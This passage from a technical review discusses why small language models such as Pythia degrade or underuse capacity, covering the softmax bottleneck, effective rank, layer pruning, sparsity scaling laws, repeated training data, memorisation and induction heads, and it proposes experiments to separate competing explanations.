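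The bottleneck mainly restricts how the model divides probability among tokens other than the most likely one. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that a model with two hidden dimensions can give the most likely token in every context the right probability, to any precision. The output vectors can sit at different points on a circle, with the hidden state pointing at the one for the most likely token. Lengthening the hidden state raises that token's probability from an equal share towards 1.

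To measure how much a low-rank output layer harms predictions in practice, Godey and colleagues froze several trained models and trained new output layers of limited rank on about 150 million tokens. Predictions became noticeably worse below a rank of about 1,000, regardless of the model's size. Pythia's 160-million-parameter model has a width of 768 and its 410-million-parameter model a width of 1,024, so the threshold falls close to where saturation stops. But the frozen models had learned their hidden states with a full-rank output layer, and a model trained with a low-rank one from the start might adapt to it. The experiment also measured a fixed reduction in prediction quality, which doesn't explain why performance would fall late in training.

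### What happens to the output layer

The evidence for a link with the decline comes from the output layer's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Godey and colleagues found that in Pythia models below 410 million parameters, these values gradually became almost equal, and then the largest abruptly came to dominate. At about the same time, the loss rose and the last layer's hidden states started to point in similar directions.

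Effective rank summarises the singular values in one number. If σ_k is the *k*-th singular value, then

p_k = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give about 2.2, although the ordinary rank is still 4. Researchers usually divide the effective rank by the largest possible rank to compare models of different widths.

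Small and large Pythia models differ in their internal layers as well as their output layer. In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) compared each model's activations during training with its activations at the end, on a scale where 1 means the same geometry. A fifth of the way through training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model scored about 0.8 in its feed-forward layers and 0.7 in its attention layers, while the 70-million and 160-million models scored about 0.5. The small models' weights also had a lower effective rank for their size, and that rank kept falling. Diehl Martinez and colleagues stress that they found only a correlation, and only in Pythia.

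### Small models that don't decline

Saturation may not affect all small models. Godey and colleagues noted that the 125-million-parameter OPT model shows no strong collapse in its last hidden states. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 new models on the Pile, using a design based on OLMo. The models had between 4 and 75 million non-embedding parameters and widths from 64 to 768, all below the threshold of 1,000. In the longest runs, the smallest model trained on 128 billion tokens, or 32,000 per non-embedding parameter. Kulkarni and colleagues report no late decline even with this much training.

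They also trained a 14-million-parameter OLMo model that matched Pythia's model of that size in everything except the order of operations within a layer. Pythia's attention and feed-forward parts process the same input in parallel, while the OLMo model's feed-forward part comes after attention and can use its result. Pythia's loss rose near the end of training as the effective rank of its output layer dropped sharply, but neither happened in the OLMo model. In another version, trained on 8 billion tokens in small batches, the effective rank fell gradually to a substantially lower level, but the loss still didn't rise.

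Since the matched models have the same width, the softmax bottleneck can't cause saturation on its own. Parallel layers can't either, because the larger Pythia models also have them. The two could matter together, if a narrow output makes the network vulnerable to instability from parallel layers. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that parallel layers may contribute, but didn't test this by adding them to the OLMo model.

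Their losses are also a reason for some caution, because a model that never became very good has less performance to lose. Typical OLMo models with 28 million non-embedding parameters had a loss near 5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.7 per cent for the correct token. Huang and colleagues' 27-million-parameter Transformer reached about 2.7 on different text. Differences in text and measurement may account for part of the gap.

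### Effective rank follows the training settings

Across the 108 models, those with higher effective rank usually had lower loss (correlation −0.70). After Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for training settings, the correlation shrank to −0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Much of the original correlation apparently arose because training settings affect both rank and loss.

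| Change in training | Effective rank of output layer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Rises in the smallest models, mixed in larger ones |
| Learning rate ends at 10 per cent of its peak, not near zero | Rises | Rises |
| More training tokens, with larger batches | Rises | Falls |

Batch size probably matters because common tokens dominate the gradient of a small batch. Their repeated updates push many output vectors in similar directions, and rare tokens don't appear often enough to counteract this. For the last row of the table, batches grew from 32 to 512 sequences as the training text grew from 8 to 128 billion tokens, so larger batches alone could explain the higher effective rank.

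Effective rank may be more informative about the effects of quantization. Kulkarni and colleagues rounded the finished models' weights with GPTQ and found that loss after rounding rose almost steadily as effective rank fell among models with 4 million non-embedding parameters. Models of this size trained with weak weight decay did well before rounding despite a very low effective rank, but rounding damaged them severely. The pattern was less consistent in the 75-million-parameter models. With training settings held constant, the correlation across all sizes was only −0.21, so effective rank explains little of the difference between models beyond what their settings explain. A plausible mechanism is that a few strong directions contain large weights, which make the rounding coarser.

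### The same bottleneck during learning

The output layer might also hold back small models by restricting what they can learn from their errors. Godey and Artzi base this argument on the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. The gradient for each token's score is that token's predicted probability, minus 1 if the token came next.

In the example with a width of 1, suppose the hidden state is 0, so each token has a probability of one third, and the next token is B. The gradients for A, B and C are 0.33, −0.67 and 0.33. The backward pass multiplies them by the output numbers and adds the results:

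0.33 × 1 + (−0.67) × 0 + 0.33 × (−1) = 0

The layers below therefore get no signal from this error. Godey and Artzi measured the effect in real models (GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3) and found that the output layer removed 95 to 99 per cent of the gradient's size. It removed somewhat less in wider models.

This measurement alone doesn't show that the problem is one of optimisation rather than capacity. The missing part of the gradient corresponds to changes in the scores that no change to the hidden state could produce while the output vectors stay fixed. The lower layers still receive the correct gradient for the hidden state. The same restriction on scores therefore appears in both the forward and backward passes.

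Godey and Artzi tried to separate the two effects with an artificial language in which each sequence repeats a single random token. A transformer of width 576 could in principle predict this language almost perfectly with any vocabulary size. In practice, it learned the language with a small vocabulary but failed with 131,072 tokens at every learning rate they tried. However, they used 640,000 sequences for every vocabulary size, so each token appeared in about 625 sequences with the smallest vocabulary and only about 5 with the largest. A shortage of examples could therefore also have caused the failure. Training the large-vocabulary version for longer would help distinguish these explanations.

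For their test on ordinary text, they trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters, all with the same layers and a width of 4,096. They set the rank of the output layer at values from 32 to 4,096 by building it from two thinner matrices. Higher ranks gave lower losses throughout training, and the full-rank model reached the rank-32 model's final loss about 16 times sooner. On benchmarks, the gains nearly levelled off by rank 1,024. The weighted average score rose from 41.4 per cent at rank 32 to 48.5 at rank 1,024 and 49.4 at rank 4,096.

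A low rank slows learning, but it restricts both the possible scores and the gradients, so this experiment doesn't show which restriction matters. It also used only 11 billion tokens, or about six per parameter, and even the rank-32 model was still improving when training ended. The gradient bottleneck also doesn't explain why a decline would come late. Godey and Artzi found that the compression in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model stayed nearly constant after the first few billion tokens.

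### Retraining and widening the output

The most direct test of the training settings would be to retrain Pythia's 14-million-parameter model with sequential layers and the matched OLMo model with parallel ones, using several seeds for each. If the OLMo model then declined too, the parallel layers would be part of the cause. Varying the batch size and weight decay within Pythia would show whether ordinary changes to the settings can prevent saturation without making the model wider.

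Researchers could also widen only the output path of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model by adding a nonlinear layer that expands the final hidden state from 128 to 1,024 dimensions before it reaches the output vectors. The scores would no longer be limited to rank 128, but the gradient would still have to pass through 128 numbers. Godey and Artzi show that this gradient limit holds for any function that computes the scores from the hidden state alone. If the expansion prevented the decline and adding the same number of parameters elsewhere didn't, the restriction on scores would be the more likely cause.

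If the nonlinear layer failed to prevent saturation, the next step would be to give the gradient another route. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) proposes a second pathway, for both predictions and gradients, that is less affected by either bottleneck. If this pathway then prevented saturation, that would suggest the problem lay in the gradient, and so in optimisation.

In the reverse experiment, researchers could limit the output layer of Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model, which doesn't saturate, to rank 128 and train the model on the full 300 billion tokens. A late decline would show that a narrow output can cause saturation in a Pythia model even when the rest of the network is large. If the model kept improving, some other effect of small size would more likely explain the small models' decline.

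## Layers and weights that can be removed

Researchers have deleted up to half the layers of some language models with little effect on their exam scores. This suggests that those models weren't short of parameters. But the deleted layers might have done little because training ended too soon or because of the network's design, and much of the harm from deleting them may not show up in exam scores.

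### Ways of pruning

Pruning means deleting part of a network. Researchers can set single weights to zero throughout the network, and the share they set to zero is the sparsity. Every layer still runs, but with fewer connections. Removing a whole layer takes out a complete step of the computation. A transformer can survive this because each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives:

x_(l+1) = x_l + f_l(x_l)

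Without layer *l*, the next layer receives x_l instead of x_(l+1). If f_l(x_l) is small compared with x_l, the two are nearly the same.

Pruning without retraining shows how much the finished network depended on the deleted part. Retraining lets the remaining parameters take over some of the deleted part's work, so pruning with retraining comes closer to testing whether a smaller network would have been enough. *Sheared LLaMA* (2023) describes pruning a Pythia model from 410 million to 160 million parameters. After about 10 billion more training tokens, it performed roughly as well as the ordinary 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The retraining took little compute, but since the pruned model only matched an ordinary model of the same size, the result isn't evidence that the 250 million removed parameters were useless.

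### Half the layers of Llama 2

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, pruned seven open models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. For each number of layers to remove, they deleted the block of that length whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions. They then fine-tuned the model to repair the join between the remaining layers, using 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, less than 0.02 per cent of Llama 2's training text.

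Accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly level as they removed more layers, then fell abruptly to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

| Models | Share of layers removed when MMLU collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) | 45 to 55 per cent |
| Mistral 7B | 35 per cent |
| Phi-2 | 25 per cent |
| Qwen | 20 per cent |

The most similar layers were usually deep in the network, though the last layer was very different from the rest. After fine-tuning, deleting the deepest layers except the last worked almost as well as searching for the best block to delete.

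Gromov and colleagues suggest that pretraining may fail to make proper use of the deep layers, or that the shallow layers may store most of the knowledge that the exams test. They don't conclude that the deep layers are redundant. They also suggest that smaller models might tolerate less pruning because they are more overtrained. The Llama 2 family offers a rough check, since Meta trained all three sizes on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 29 for the largest. Performance collapsed within the same fairly narrow range of pruning for all three, though differences in size and depth could be hiding an effect of training length.

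### What an exam score misses

On a multiple-choice exam, the model only has to rank the right answer first. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 70 per cent and each of the three others 10 per cent. If pruning lowers the right answer to 31 per cent and raises each of the others to 23 per cent, the model still gets the question right, but its loss on that answer rises from 0.36 to 1.17.

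Gromov and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, the loss on web text rose slowly and steadily as they removed layers, whereas the MMLU scores stayed level for a stretch. Any amount of pruning also made Llama 2 70B worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The deleted layers were therefore useful, even though removing them hardly changed the MMLU scores.

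The average loss can also hide damage to a model's predictions of rare text. If rare facts account for 1 per cent of tokens and pruning raises the loss on them by 2, the model gives the right tokens about a seventh of their former probability, but the average loss rises by only 0.02. A fair test of spare capacity would need to measure the loss on rare facts separately.

*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) argues that the best layers to delete can change with the data and the measure of damage, so redundancy isn't a fixed property of a model.

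### Why deep layers may change little

Most current language models use Pre-LN, a design that may explain why deep layers are easy to remove. Pre-LN rescales the hidden state to a standard size before each layer processes it. The layer then adds its output to the original, unscaled hidden state, which keeps growing.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple calculation of this growth. If every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the hidden state after *L* layers has a length of about √L. The fifth layer adds its vector to a state of length 2, turning it by about 27 degrees. The 65th layer adds a vector of the same length to a state of length 8, turning it by only 7 degrees. Gromov and colleagues' method would delete the later layer.

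Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, studied what this growth does to learning. The rescaling divides the hidden state by its spread, σ_l, so a small change in the input to layer *l* changes the output by roughly

I + J_l/σ_l

Here I is the identity, which passes the change on unmodified, and J_l is the layer's response to its rescaled input. As σ_l grows, the second term shrinks, and the layer acts almost as an identity map. Sun and colleagues prove that σ_l² grows at least linearly with depth and at most exponentially. Their argument that very deep layers must approach the identity applies to the exponential case and assumes independent, normally distributed weights and hidden states.

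One useful experiment compares two 130-million-parameter models that differ only in where they rescale the hidden state. The Pre-LN model rescales the input to each layer, and removing almost any single layer after the first hardly affected its accuracy on ARC-Easy. The Post-LN model rescales after adding the layer's output. Removing one of its early layers also had little effect, but removing a deep layer lowered accuracy more. *Mix-LN* (2024) reports that gradients at the start of training followed a matching pattern, weak in the deep layers under Pre-LN and in the early layers under Post-LN.

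The two models had the same number of parameters, so neither spare capacity nor a shortage of text explains why the removable layers differed between them. But both models had layers that contributed little, so the experiment is better evidence about which layers contribute little than about why any do.

Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the rescaled input to layer *l* by √l to slow the growth. The method lowered the loss in models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters. But they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on only 20 billion tokens, fewer than three per parameter, so the method may mainly have helped that model learn faster.

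Later results also cast doubt on LayerNorm Scaling as a remedy. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that it did not clearly improve the use of deep layers, whereas models that gained layers during training used their later layers more. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary Pre-LN models kept improving up to 256. Extra layers can evidently still lower the loss at the depths developers normally use, even if each one changes the hidden state very little.

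### What the second half of a model does

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B one at a time while the model processed mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half changed their computations much less and had almost no effect on how the model processed later tokens. Yet the second-half layers were about as important as earlier ones for predicting the current token.

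Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token. This could explain why Gromov and colleagues saw the loss rise steadily while MMLU scores held up, since small adjustments to probabilities often leave the top answer unchanged. It doesn't fully explain why mathematics scores dropped. Errors could build up over a long written solution, but MMLU scores held up even when the pruned model had to write out its reasoning before answering.

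Csordás and colleagues think models underuse the second half of their layers, because the models didn't use more layers on harder problems. They also found that layers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model best matched layers at the same relative depth in a 1.5-billion-parameter one, as if the larger model had spread similar work over more steps.

Similar hidden states are weaker evidence that layers are idle. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, define a measure that equals the number of layers, L, if the layers' hidden states are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. If every layer adds something completely new, the measure is still only

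2L/(L + 1)

For 80 layers, the value is 1.98. Each hidden state contains everything that earlier layers added, so neighbouring states look alike regardless of how useful the layers are.

### What scaling laws say about sparse models

Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, measured the effect of removing single weights during training. They trained 48 versions of T5, a language model that fills in missing text, and 112 image models, gradually setting up to 87.5 per cent of the weights to zero. Their results fit this law:

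L = (a(1 − S)^b + c)/N^α + (d/D)^β + E

S is the sparsity, N is the number of weights that remain, and D is the amount of training data. The other letters are fitted constants. Sparsity affects only the parameter term. The next table compares sparse and dense networks from the T5 results, trained on the same amount of text.

| Sparsity | Weights before pruning | Dense network with the same loss | Share of original size |
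|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2N | 1.59N | 80 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 4N | 2.16N | 54 per cent |
| 87.5 per cent | 8N | 2.63N | 33 per cent |

Deleting half the weights therefore did about as much harm as making the original network a fifth smaller. Many weights contributed less than average, but deleting them still made the network worse.

According to the law, these equivalences hold for any amount of training data, so longer training shouldn't change how much of a network can be removed for a given drop in performance. But even the shortest T5 runs used about 190 tokens per remaining weight for the largest networks, so the experiment provides little evidence about badly undertrained models. The law is also additive, so it leaves out any interaction between parameters and data.

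Frantar and colleagues also found that the best sparsity rises with training length. Their comparison fixes the number of weights that remain, so a higher sparsity means starting with a larger network. The finding therefore doesn't show that longer training makes more of a network removable. A larger starting network takes more compute to train, which leaves compute for less text. When there is already plenty of text, training on somewhat less does little harm, and the larger network is worth the extra compute. For T5, 50 per cent sparsity became the best choice at under three times the compute-optimal amount of training if the hardware could skip the zeros, and at about 70 times if it couldn't.

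### Pruning at different points in training

If layers are idle because training was short, the share that can be removed should shrink as models train on more tokens, but it should stay about the same if the architecture makes them idle. In 2024, Gromov and colleagues called for pruning tests across pretraining checkpoints, but no study appears to have pruned finished models of the same size trained on different numbers of tokens and reported how many layers each can lose.

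The closest test is in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (Tao, Cheng and Xie, 2026), which also cites a layer-dropping study by He and colleagues that tracks redundancy during training. Tao and colleagues skipped one layer at a time, without retraining, at five checkpoints from about 10 to 100 per cent of the way through training, and counted how often this changed the model's top prediction for the next token. The table gives the change in that rate between the first and last checkpoints, averaged over layers, on Wikipedia text.

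| Model | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | +7.0 |
| Pythia 1.4B | +4.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +2.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | +1.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.5 |

Most of the models came to depend more on each layer, as the short-training explanation predicts. OLMo 2 7B came to depend less on each layer for general text, mathematics and code as its training increased from roughly 55 to 550 tokens per parameter.

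Later checkpoints also have lower learning rates, which confounded the studies of quantization damage in a similar way. A late model might simply be more sensitive to any disturbance. Tao and colleagues tested this in six training runs of Pythia's 160-million-parameter model. Between the earlier and later checkpoints, the share of predictions that changed when a layer was skipped rose from 29 to 37 per cent, and the typical layer's output grew from 39 to 59 per cent of the size of the hidden state. When the researchers applied disturbances of equal relative size at both checkpoints, the later model was slightly less sensitive on average, though more sensitive to the smallest disturbances. Skipping a layer probably did more harm late in training because the layers contributed more to the hidden state.

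The ranking of layers by importance changed less across checkpoints than the size of their effects. The rank correlation was typically 0.91 between consecutive checkpoints and was 0.68 between the first and last. This is what we would expect if the architecture largely determines which layers matter and training changes how much they matter.

Gahtan and colleagues' measurements also differ between model families. In Pythia 1.4B, the similarity between hidden states beyond what accumulation alone produces fell from 44 to 26 per cent between 2 billion and 300 billion training tokens. In three OLMo 2 models, it settled early at about 40 per cent and stayed there through 5 trillion tokens. Longer training seems to make layers more distinct in some designs or training recipes but not others.

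None of this shows how many layers could be removed from a model at once. Skipping either of two layers may be harmless because the other can make up for it, but removing both could then do serious damage. For this reason, Tao and colleagues warn against using their results to choose several layers to remove. Frantar and colleagues note that SparseGPT, an earlier method for removing individual weights, pruned very large models without retraining, but that it was unclear whether this would work on smaller, much less undertrained models.

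## Repeated data, memorisation and induction heads

A model that sees most of its training text once may still see some passages hundreds of times. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Hernandez and colleagues that repeating part of the data makes a model worse. The damage can be large even when the repeated share is small, and it especially affects copying from earlier text and induction heads, which do much of that copying. According to the capacity explanation, memorising the repeated passages takes up parameters that the model would otherwise use for general mechanisms.

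### How an induction head works

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads as attention heads that predict token B when token A appears again, if B followed A earlier in the text. For example, if a story introduces a character called Orla Venn, an induction head makes "Venn" more likely the next time "Orla" appears, even if the name never appeared in the training text.

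The usual circuit needs two layers. A head in the earlier layer adds information to each token about the token before it, so in "Orla Venn", "Venn" holds information about "Orla". When "Orla" appears again, the induction head in the later layer uses this information to attend to "Venn" and copies it as the predicted next token. This is a form of in-context learning, in which a model uses information in its prompt without changing its weights.

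A model that has memorised a passage can predict the next word without copying it from earlier in the text. Repeated passages could therefore weaken induction heads by making them less useful during training, even if the network had ample capacity for both memorisation and induction heads.

Repetition can help induction heads form as well as hinder them. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* reports that they are more likely to form when word pairs recur often and the second word reliably follows the first. The model can memorise a passage that recurs throughout training, but when a pair recurs within a passage, an induction head can predict the second word by copying it from earlier in the text.

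### Why the harm might peak at a middle number of repeats

Experiments on this question usually draw a fixed share of the training tokens, *f*, from a small set of passages that each appear *R* times. The rest of the text is fresh. If the run has *D* tokens in total, the number of distinct tokens is

U = D(1 − f + f/R)

With *f* at 10 per cent and *R* at 100, the repeated passages, counted once, are only 0.1 per cent of *D*, and *U* is still 90.1 per cent of *D*. Chai and Xiong describe a 2026 study by Chudnovsky and colleagues that repeated 10 per cent of the tokens up to 20,000 times to find which number of repeats raises the loss most.

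The capacity explanation predicts that an intermediate number of repetitions harms the model most. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters trains on 100 billion tokens, 10 billion of them from repeated passages. Assume that memorising a token takes 4 bits and that the model can store 3.6 bits per parameter, the capacity Morris and colleagues measured.

| Appearances of each passage | Distinct repeated tokens | Bits needed to memorise them | Share of the model's storage |
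|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 billion | 20 billion | 560 per cent |
| 10 | 1 billion | 4 billion | 110 per cent |
| 100 | 100 million | 400 million | 11 per cent |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 40 million | 1 per cent |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 0.1 per cent |

A passage that appears twice is hardly worth memorising. At 10,000 appearances, memorising is well worth it but uses almost none of the model's storage. The harm from repetition should be greatest in between, where memorising is worthwhile and also uses a large part of that storage.

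But a peak could also come from the way networks learn. Once a network has memorised a passage, its loss on that passage is close to zero, so the passage barely changes the weights. If a passage appears 10,000 times, this happens early, and the rest of the run is almost ordinary training on the fresh 90 per cent of the data. If it appears only twice, it still acts much like fresh text. If passages appear an intermediate number of times, the network may spend most of the run partway through memorising them. Its updates then fit the details of those passages at the expense of patterns that would help with new text, which would harm the network even if it had spare capacity.

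Chai and Xiong compared training runs with the same model size, text and number of repeats, but in a different order. Replaying one block of text several times before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Capacity alone can't explain the difference, because the network had the same number of parameters and the same amount to memorise. Repetition also did more harm with more predictable text, even though such text should take fewer bits to memorise.

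### Examples and features in the same two dimensions

The toy model of superposition shows in more detail how memorised examples and general features compete. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained it on limited datasets. In their main experiment, the model had to compress 10,000 features, each active 0.1 per cent of the time, into two dimensions. They varied the number of training examples and kept the width and number of features fixed.

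With few examples, the feature directions looked disorderly, but the hidden states of the examples formed a regular polygon with one example at each corner. The network was storing examples, and each of the *T* examples took up 2/*T* of a dimension. With about 5,000 examples or more, five features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. In between, neither arrangement was clean and the test loss was higher. More data therefore made the network worse on new examples before making it better, a pattern known as double descent. The same pattern appeared in wider networks.

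The two dimensions forced some overlap in every case, but the amount of data determined whether examples or features overlapped. Crowded directions in one of these networks are therefore not enough to show that the task had too many features.

Adam Jermyn, who published a replication alongside Henighan and colleagues' results, tested what makes the network switch from storing examples to learning features. Stronger weight decay did not make it switch at a smaller dataset. It should have if the network switches when it can no longer fit all the examples in, because smaller weights make it harder to keep examples apart. Networks trained on features of very different frequencies all switched once each feature had appeared about ten times. This favours a data explanation, though the pattern was less clear in networks with more dimensions.

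Jermyn also repeated some of the examples. In a dataset of 30,000, one example that appeared five times took the place of one of the five features the network would otherwise have learned. When more than five examples were repeated, the network stored five of them and none of the features. This is the most direct support for the capacity explanation, since the memorised examples displaced general features in a network without room for both.

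A rough calculation predicts when this happens. Learning a feature helps every time the feature appears in the *T* examples. Memorising an example helps with all its active features, but only in its *R* copies. With *n* features, memorising is worth more when *R* exceeds roughly *T*/*n*. On larger datasets, the observed threshold was about 0.4*T*/*n*. Adding enough fresh examples should therefore make a repeated one no longer worth memorising. However, there is no reason to think a language model is nearly as cramped as a network with 5,000 features per dimension.

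### What four epochs are worth

In language models, the best-measured case is repetition of the whole training text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters, some of them for many epochs. They estimated how much fresh text would have been as useful as the repeated text:

D′ = U[1 + R*(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))]

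Here *U* is the number of distinct tokens, *R* is the number of epochs and *D′* is the equivalent number of fresh tokens. The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value, and their fit put it at about 15. For four epochs,

D′ = U[1 + 15(1 − e^(−3/15))] = U[1 + 15 × 0.181] ≈ 3.7U

The three extra epochs are thus equivalent to 2.7 epochs of fresh text. Sixteen epochs are equivalent to about 10.5 epochs of fresh text, and further repetition can never raise the equivalent above 16. In a direct comparison, the 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5 per cent higher than that of the same model trained on 178 billion fresh tokens.

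Huang and colleagues let R* grow with the number of distinct tokens per parameter. With their constants, four epochs on the same data are equivalent to about 3.3 epochs of fresh data at 12.5 distinct tokens per parameter, and about 3.8 at 400. They saw no overfitting within four epochs. In models with 60 to 778 million parameters, the loss on held-out text was still falling in the fourth epoch, even with the smallest training set.

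The formula can't describe overfitting, because *D′* never falls as the number of epochs rises. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that it underestimates the loss of runs that got worse partway through, such as those of 44 epochs. Chai and Xiong trained models for up to 16 epochs. In about a quarter of the runs where they could make the comparison, the model ended with a higher loss than after one epoch on the same text. They therefore fitted the cost of repetition directly:

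ΔL = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1)N/U

ΔL is the extra loss, in bits per byte, compared with training the same model on the same number of fresh tokens. *N* is the number of parameters, including embeddings. After four epochs, ΔL is about 0.003 with 20 distinct tokens per parameter, but 0.031 with 2.

### Larger models suffer more from repeats

In Chai and Xiong's formula, repeated text does more harm to models with more parameters. If the harm came from using up scarce capacity, adding parameters should reduce it. When they trained models on the same text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. The same variable, *z*, also tracked the harm when they repeated only part of the text, though with a different exponent.

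Larger networks may suffer more from repeated data because they have room to memorise more of it. If so, the harm would come from memorising itself, and a shortage of parameters would limit it. Some of the increase in harm with size may also come from the comparison with models trained on fresh text, because larger models tend to gain more from fresh text.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that optimiser settings can determine whether extra parameters make a model worse. They trained models on just 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one, even after they tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each size. When they tuned weight decay as well, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. The best values were 0.8 for the smallest model (150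 million parameters) and 3.2 for the two largest.

The 1.4-billion-parameter model evidently did badly because of its settings. These models were not mainly limited by their number of parameters, either. Kim and colleagues' fit predicts that even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43, and averaging the predictions of three 300-million-parameter models gave a lower loss than that.

These conditions are extreme, with about one distinct token for every seven parameters in the largest model. Kim and colleagues also repeated the whole text and measured losses and benchmark scores. Their results make it plausible that stronger weight decay would protect induction heads when a small part of the text repeats, but they didn't test this.

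### When in-context learning fades

Long training can also make a network stop relying on its context. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of handwritten characters with labels. The network had to label the last character in each sequence. Another example of that character always appeared earlier in the sequence with its label, and each character kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore either copy the label from the context or memorise it.

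To test which it did, the researchers randomly relabelled the characters 0 or 1 in each test sequence, so the model could get the right answer only from the context. Accuracy on this test rose and then fell, while the training loss kept falling.

The researchers suspected that memorising labels and using the context compete for room in the hidden state. Consistent with this, context use peaked higher and declined more slowly in wider networks. When the researchers trained networks on data that allowed only one strategy, extra width helped with memorising labels but didn't consistently help with using the context. This suggests that wider networks kept using the context because the two strategies competed less for room.

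Weight decay also stopped the decline without any increase in width, at least for as long as the researchers trained the networks. It worked when they applied it to the feed-forward layers, which earlier research had linked to stored knowledge, but not when they applied it only to the attention layers. However, networks trained with weight decay memorised little, so this result doesn't show that a narrow network had room for both strategies.

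Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined a two-layer network with 64 dimensions. They found that the induction heads in its second layer survived after in-context learning faded, and that memorisation reused them. The first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. The second-layer heads then used memory to pick out a character's usual label from those in the context. When the researchers replaced the second layer with its final version at earlier points in training, the network behaved much as it had without the replacement.

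Changing the data also prevented the fading. In the original task, the earlier example and the final character were different drawings of the same character, which may have made matching them slightly unreliable. When the two drawings were identical, in-context learning persisted, even though the network was no wider and had as many characters to learn. Competition between the strategies may still be necessary for the fading, and the researchers' mathematical model includes it. But in that model, in-context learning fades only if memorisation eventually gives a lower loss.

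There are good reasons to doubt that the same thing happens in large language models. In the 2023 study's standard set-up, the network trained on 32,000 images for up to 50 million steps, enough to label each image more than 1,500 times on average. When the researchers used more kinds of character, so that each appeared less often, in-context learning declined more slowly. Fresh text also keeps introducing names and definitions that a model can't have memorised, whereas the labels in the experiments never changed.

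The uneven frequencies of words should also help. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Chan and colleagues that networks trained on unevenly distributed classes memorised the common ones and used context for the rare ones. In the 2023 experiments, moderately uneven frequencies delayed the decline. Replacing the images with token vectors from LLaMA models didn't prevent it, but the task was still to match examples with labels. None of the experiments trained a large language model on ordinary text. The decline is a more plausible risk for a small model trained many times on a limited collection than for a large one trained mostly on fresh text.

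### Fresh tokens and repeated tokens

The number of training tokens per parameter doesn't show how much of the text was repeated. The next table uses Chai and Xiong's formula to estimate roughly how much repetition matters for models that all train on 100 tokens per parameter.

| Epochs | Distinct tokens per parameter | Extra loss compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | none |
| 4 | 25 | 0.002 bits per byte |
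| 8 | 12.5 | 0.011 bits per byte |
| 16 | 6.25 | 0.052 bits per byte |

The increase in loss from repeating data for four epochs is about the smallest difference that Chai and Xiong could reliably detect. For 16 epochs, the increase is about 0.16 per token if a token averages 4.5 bytes. That is more than the difference of 0.11 between the 2.7-billion-parameter Cerebras-GPT model and the similar Pythia model, which trained on nearly six times as many tokens.

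Training longer on fresh text should therefore reduce the harm from a few repeated passages, because they become a smaller share of the training data, whereas training longer on the same text increases the benefit of memorising it. Recovery with fresh text would fit both the capacity explanation and the optimisation one, since diluting the repeats reduces both the benefit of memorising them and their effect on the weights.

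Researchers could better separate the explanations by training narrow and wide networks on the same mix of fresh and repeated passages, tuning weight decay for each, and measuring how well their induction heads copy unfamiliar sequences. If memorised text takes up capacity that induction heads need, the wide network should lose less of its copying ability. Copying should suffer at both widths if memorising mainly makes it less useful to look back at earlier text.

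## An extended-training experiment to separate the explanations

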